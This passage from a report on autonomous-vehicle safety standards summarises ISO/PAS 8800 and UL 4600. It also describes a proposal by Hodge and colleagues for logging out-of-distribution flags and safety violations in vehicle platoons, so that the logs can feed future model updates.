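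ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends this approach to AI in vehicles. It covers technical safety measures during operation, field data collection, periodic re-evaluation of the safety argument, and the retraining and reapproval of models. It leaves the detailed requirements to each project because AI applications vary widely and the technology is changing quickly. ISO already lists it for revision.

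UL 4600, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), includes vehicles that operate as a team, "such as a platoon". It requires a safety case, which UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) describes as a structured argument supported by evidence. The standard covers the validation of machine-learning functions but doesn't set acceptable risk levels or require a specific technology, according to OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. A manufacturer that relied on an OOD flag would therefore have to justify its own limits for missed failures and false alarms.

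Hodge and colleagues say that, to support such a justification once vehicles are on the road, the system should keep checking its safety requirements and log every violation. They also say the manufacturer should plan in advance how to respond to an alert, assess its impact and correct the cause. For a platoon, the log could record each flag, the posterior, the action and what the sign actually showed. These records would also provide the counts for the next version of the CPTs.
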